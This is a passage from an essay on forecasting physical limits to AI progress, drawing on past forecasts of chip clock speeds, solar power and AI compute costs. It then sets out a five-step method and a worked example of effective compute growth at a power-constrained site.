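| 2016 | 28.8 gigahertz | 9.4 gigahertz |

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives actual speeds of 3 to 4 gigahertz for the generation of chips that the 2001 roadmap dated to 2010. The roadmap's forecast was about three times too high, and even the revised forecast was too high. Yet the contributors had already assumed slower growth than the earlier trend, which would have taken processors past 100 gigahertz by 2010.

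They were wrong about heat. The power a chip uses for switching follows a simple rule:

**switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

For decades, smaller transistors also worked at lower voltages, so engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without producing more heat per square centimetre. The roadmap projected that the voltage would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. That drop alone would have cut the energy used per switch ninefold. But transistors leak current at low voltages, and by 2014 the voltage had levelled off between 0.5 and 2 volts. Intel had cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling.

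Engineers had foreseen the problem. Fred Pollack of Intel presented a chart of rising power density in 1999, and Kahng warned that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016, or about 24% a year. But the industry had overcome other obstacles that once had no known solution, and it described its figures as targets. Robert Dennard, who worked out in 1974 how transistors improve as they shrink, later wrote that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

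The limit on clock speed still holds, but computers kept getting faster because chipmakers put many processors on one chip and ran them side by side. NVIDIA's H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, barely faster than the 1.7 gigahertz in the roadmap for 2001. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising and still have been wrong to conclude that AI would run short of computing.

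### Solar power

Official forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake. In 2010, when solar panels supplied 0.1% of the world's electricity, the IEA's *Technology Roadmap Solar photovoltaic energy* set out a path to 3,000 gigawatts of capacity and 11% of the world's electricity by 2050. The agency presented this as an ambitious goal that required strong policies.

The world reached that level about 24 years early. IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from a research programme linked to the agency, finds that solar capacity approached 3,000 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and covered about 10.5% of electricity demand. De l'Epine (2026), its lead author, reported in April that the total had passed 3,000 gigawatts.

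The agency's later projections were also too low. The main scenario in its 2018 outlook had yearly solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, and write in pv magazine that even the most ambitious 2022 scenario had installations peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world passed that level in 2025, when it installed 698 gigawatts.

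Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, looked for the cause and found that the projections seemed to assume that only new policies could increase installations. But the cost of a solar panel has fallen 20–25% each time total production has doubled. If the world had started with 500 gigawatts in 2018 and added 100 a year for two decades, the total would have doubled more than twice and the cost would have fallen by 40–50%. It makes little sense to expect annual installations to stay flat while the cost falls that much.

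Koomey also suspected that the agency's model contained an arbitrary cap on solar and wind power, meant to represent the difficulty of fitting them into a grid. He and his colleagues had found three layers of such caps in a US government model around 1999. The caps held back wind power even when the researchers imposed high carbon taxes in the model. A forecaster can easily mistake a cap like this for a finding, because the output shows growth levelling off but doesn't show that someone set the level beforehand.

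Growth eased the constraint on solar power but tightened the one on clock speeds. Making more panels made each one cheaper, which helped to sell the next batch. Raising the clock speed produced more heat, which made the next increase harder. In AI, better algorithms resemble solar panels if AI helps to discover the next ones. Adding a gigawatt at a crowded part of the grid is more like raising the clock speed, because it makes the next gigawatt harder to add.

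Solar power now faces a constraint of the second type. IEA-PVPS reports that growth in yearly installations slowed from about 30% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, and that the main obstacle is shifting from the price of panels to the grid's ability to use their output. De l'Epine thinks installations can't reach 1,000 gigawatts a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. Lopez and his colleagues expect the world to reach that level by 2030.

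### Two forecasts of limits on AI

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) studied 1,058 research papers to find how much computing it takes to improve an AI system. For image recognition, compute grew with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took roughly 500 times as much compute. Theory suggests that the fourth power might be enough, which would mean 16 times as much.

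They then calculated how much computation and money future targets would require. The best program of 2020 misclassified 11.5% of the images in a standard test, and had taken about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train. Reducing the error to 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion, even on the more favourable of their two formulas. They considered such requirements prohibitive, and concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets along current trends and that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods.

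Companies have since achieved most of that increase in compute, though for language models. GPT-6 Astra probably took about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 14,000 times as much as the image program. At the 2020 price, its training would have cost $14 billion. Based on the costs of a one-gigawatt site, a run of that size, with 100,000 chips running for 100 days, costs about $0.5–0.9 billion. The price of a FLOP has therefore fallen 15- to 30-fold, partly because chips now use less precise numbers.

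Algorithms have improved as well. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, but their cost projections didn't include these gains. Six years at that rate would be equivalent to a hundredfold increase. Together with cheaper computing, this would reduce the cost of the $100 billion target to roughly $40–65 million.

The calculation doesn't prove that anyone could reach a 5% error for this price. Thompson and his colleagues warned that gains in algorithms might help less at the frontier, or might depend on more compute. Experiments by Gundlach's group later supported this. Some of the remaining errors in such tests also come from wrong or ambiguous labels, which no amount of computing can fix. But the calculation does show that a cost that looks prohibitive in a forecast with fixed technology can quickly become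 affordable as technology improves.

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested whether a growth rate could continue, rather than whether a target could be reached. OpenAI had found that the compute used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this continued, by June 2026 training one model would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years.

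Their conclusion hardly depended on the assumptions. If the price of computing halved every two years, the date moved only to May 2027. They also estimated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If their chip count was off by a factor of ten, that date would shift by only one year, because the computing needed grows about tenfold a year on this trend.

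Lohn and Musser were right, and the trend had probably broken before they published. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, an earlier forum post, pointed out that staying on the trend would already take about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. By September 2026 the old trend would have required about 10^31 FLOP for one model, about 7,000 times as much as Astra used.

Even with slower growth, training compute rose about 4,700-fold from GPT-3 to Astra, doubling roughly every six months. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gives the same doubling time for the whole period since deep learning took off. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in computing, and that part of their forecast has been less accurate.

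In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019), Ben Garfinkel drew a broader conclusion from the same OpenAI data. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. He considered it reasonable to expect an early slowdown and disappointing results. Growth in compute did slow, from more than elevenfold a year to about fourfold, but progress in AI did not stall. Knowing that an input can't keep growing at its present rate is little help in predicting what people will achieve with the amount they can still get.

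### Why famous examples mislead

People remember forecasts that failed badly. A critic can accuse AI forecasters of ignoring physical limits by citing clock speeds, or of inventing limits by citing solar panels or the 1999 prediction that computers would use half of America's electricity. These examples don't show how often either mistake happens.

The same energy forecasters also made errors in the other direction. In 2010 the IEA set a goal of 200 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020 and another of 140 gigawatts of solar thermal power, which uses the Sun's heat to drive a turbine. The sustainability institute IISD reported that the agency later expected the first goal to be met in 2015 and the second only in 2025–2030. Solar thermal power had slowed because of competition from cheap solar panels and American shale gas, not because of a physical limit.

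In *IEA World Energy Outlook*, Teske finds that the International Energy Agency's outlooks overestimated the role of nuclear power and of capturing carbon from power plants. Lopez and his colleagues found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate, but charts of accurate projections don't become famous. Forecasters have also overestimated progress in computing. A 2004 roadmap predicted quantum computers with 50 quantum bits by 2012, and Markov criticizes it for assuming solutions long before anyone had developed them.

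A fairer test would score every forecast in a set chosen before the results were known, such as the IEA's roadmaps of that period, which were meant to cover 19 technologies. Until someone does this for many technologies, the record is more useful for learning how forecasts fail than for estimating how often they fail.

### Exploratory engineering

A forecaster can also study a technology before anyone can build it. Exploratory engineering means working out a design in enough detail to check whether known physics permits it.

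Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903. He derived the equation for a rocket's change in speed:

**change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel)**

To escape the Earth's gravity, a rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out (e^(11.2 ÷ 4.5)), which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder produces an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh more than 70,000 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend hydrogen and oxygen 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

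Arthur C. Clarke did the same for communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot. Clarke proposed three such satellites to relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

Both examples come from Denain and Ho's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published in Epoch AI's newsletter. They admit that they chose successes, and that a list including all the failures might look much less encouraging. The method also doesn't predict dates. Tsiolkovsky's equation was as true in 1903 as in 1944, but it couldn't have been used to predict the 41-year wait.

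### A proposal for studying future technologies

Denain and Ho think people who debate advanced AI have studied how capable it could become, but have hardly asked how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. They quote Ajeya Cotra's prediction that within a year or two, a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Whether this is plausible depends on how hard these technologies are to develop as well as on how capable the agents are.

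They propose that some researchers should:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do. It might replace any remote worker and need one H100 chip to run, for example. Researchers would also specify the number of AIs, their speed and the machines they control.
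3. Estimate how long such AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

In reply to the objection that people have done this already, Denain and Ho say they could find only one public example that includes AI, Binder's solar design. They say most studies estimate economic growth, which reveals little about when a particular technology will arrive, or rely on analogies such as the growth of fruit fly populations. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg studied self-replicating probes in detail, but didn't work out what AI workers would change.

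Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for this exercise to be useful. They reply by citing the successes of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, and add that showing a route exists is easier than predicting when someone will complete it. That is a good defence of studying whether a technology is possible. But their third step can also include estimating how long development would take, and those successes don't show that anyone can do this.

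Critics also say that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest modelling a weaker AI instead. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, the method doesn't settle the question, because smarter ones might still succeed. But analysts would learn from the failure which ability the smarter AIs would need.

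### A procedure in five steps

The past forecasts and the earlier comparisons of limits suggest a way to judge any claim that a physical constraint will hold AI back:

1. Name the kind of limit and the conditions under which it applies.
2. Measure the gap between what exists and what the limit allows, or what the forecast requires, as a factor.
3. Use the rate of improvement to turn that factor into years.
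4. Look for substitutes.
5. Check how much of the final result the constraint governs.

Even a law of physics may apply more narrowly than people assume, so the conditions attached to a limit matter. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction limits how small a spot a lens can focus that light onto. Markov's figures give a minimum of 193 ÷ 2.8, or about 69 nanometres, for the lasers that factories used for years. Factories still used those lasers for several generations of chips, from 45 down to 14 nanometres. Diffraction still blurred the light, but it didn't set the size of the finished transistor. Engineers distorted the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right, and they can also build up a fine pattern from several exposures.

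Measuring the gap shows whether a limit is close enough to matter. Markov cites calculations from basic physics that would let the number of transistors on a chip keep doubling for another 150 or even 600 years, when the industry itself expected 10 to 20. He considers limits that are both fundamental and close to present practice rare, and gives one example, which follows from the time signals take to travel between processors. However many processors share a calculation, the number of steps can't fall much below:

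**(steps on one processor)^(1 ÷ (dimensions + 1))**

A calculation of 10^12 steps would still take about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and about 1,000 on a three-dimensional one. Stacking circuits would speed this calculation up only by a factor of ten, even with an unlimited number of layers.

To turn a gap into a time, divide logarithms:

**years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)**

The formula also shows that an error in the limit matters less when growth is faster. If something grows 4.2-fold a year, a limit ten times higher delays the end of the trend by only 1.6 years. At 8% a year, the delay is 30 years. Before arguing about the exact limit, people should therefore ask how fast the trend is approaching it and whether that rate will last. The rate may rise as production grows, as with solar panels, or fall, as with clock speeds.

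A substitute relieves a constraint only if it arrives in time. Engines and fuel cells arrived in time when gas turbines were scarce, but a chip factory that nobody has started to build can't be ready before 2030.

The last step prevents a correct claim about one part from leading to a false claim about the whole. For instance, more expensive electricity raises the total cost of an AI site only modestly. But a small part can also limit all the others, as in the bottleneck formula.

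### Why ceilings and breakthroughs need different evidence

A physical limit holds only if every way around it fails, and a breakthrough happens only if every step of at least one route works. People tend to judge these parts one at a time, which makes it easy to overestimate how likely either outcome is.

Suppose there are five ways around a power shortage, and each has an 80% chance of failing. If the chances are independent, the shortage has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of lasting. Now suppose a new kind of chip needs five inventions, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The chip also has a 33% chance of working. Judging each alternative or invention separately can therefore mislead both a sceptic who expects the shortage to last and an optimist who expects the chip to work.

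The chances that different routes around a constraint will work are rarely independent. Gas engines, batteries and data centres in orbit are separate ways to address a power shortage, but none of them helps a company that can't get chips. Routes that share a requirement should count as a single route for that requirement. A limit set by physical law is the extreme case, because it blocks every route that meets its conditions.

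A claim that power will limit AI over the next two years can also be strong, even if the same claim about the next thirty would be weak. To show that a company will be short of power in 2028, a sceptic only has to show that not enough new supply can arrive by then, and lead times are good evidence of that. Showing that AI will never have enough power would require ruling out every future energy source.

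### A worked case: ten times more effective compute without more power

Suppose a company has a one-gigawatt site and can't get any more power. How long would it take to increase its effective compute tenfold?

The constraint is a supply limit, and the gap is a factor of 10. More efficient chips are one substitute for power. If efficiency rises 40% a year, the top of EPRI's range, the company can close the gap in ln 10 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 6.8 years, as long as it keeps buying new chips. If it replaces a fifth of them each year, its average chip will always be a couple of years behind the newest, but the site will still improve at 40% a year. A tenfold gain is also well below the limit for present transistors.

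Better algorithms are another substitute. If they improve threefold a year, within the range of most estimates, the combined gain from algorithms and chips is 4.2-fold a year, and the company needs only about 1.6 years. Over that time, algorithms contribute a factor of 5.8 and chips only 1.7, so the estimated time depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the rate researchers know least well.

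That threefold yearly rate may not hold for a company with fixed power. Gundlach's group estimates that part of the measured progress appears only because compute grows, with the benefit proportional to compute^0.35. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, this part contributes a factor of 1.65, which leaves 1.82 for new methods. At fixed power, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, so this part contributes 1.12. Algorithms would then improve about twofold a year (1.82 × 1.12) instead of threefold.

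| Assumption about algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year | Combined with 40% from chips | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Threefold a year | 3 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Partly dependent on scale | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Half the pace, so a threefold gain takes two years | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| The rate measured for very small models | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

An error about chips matters less here. If chip efficiency rose only 8% a year, as it recently has at constant precision, while algorithms still improved threefold a year, the company would need about 2 years instead of 1.6. But if algorithms also improved only 1.3-fold a year, it would need nearly 7 years.

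Without the power shortage, the company's training compute would have kept growing 4.2-fold a year. If its algorithms had also improved threefold a year, it would have reached the tenfold gain in about 11 months. The shortage therefore delays the company by about 8 months if progress in algorithms doesn't depend on scale, and by about 15 months if it partly does.
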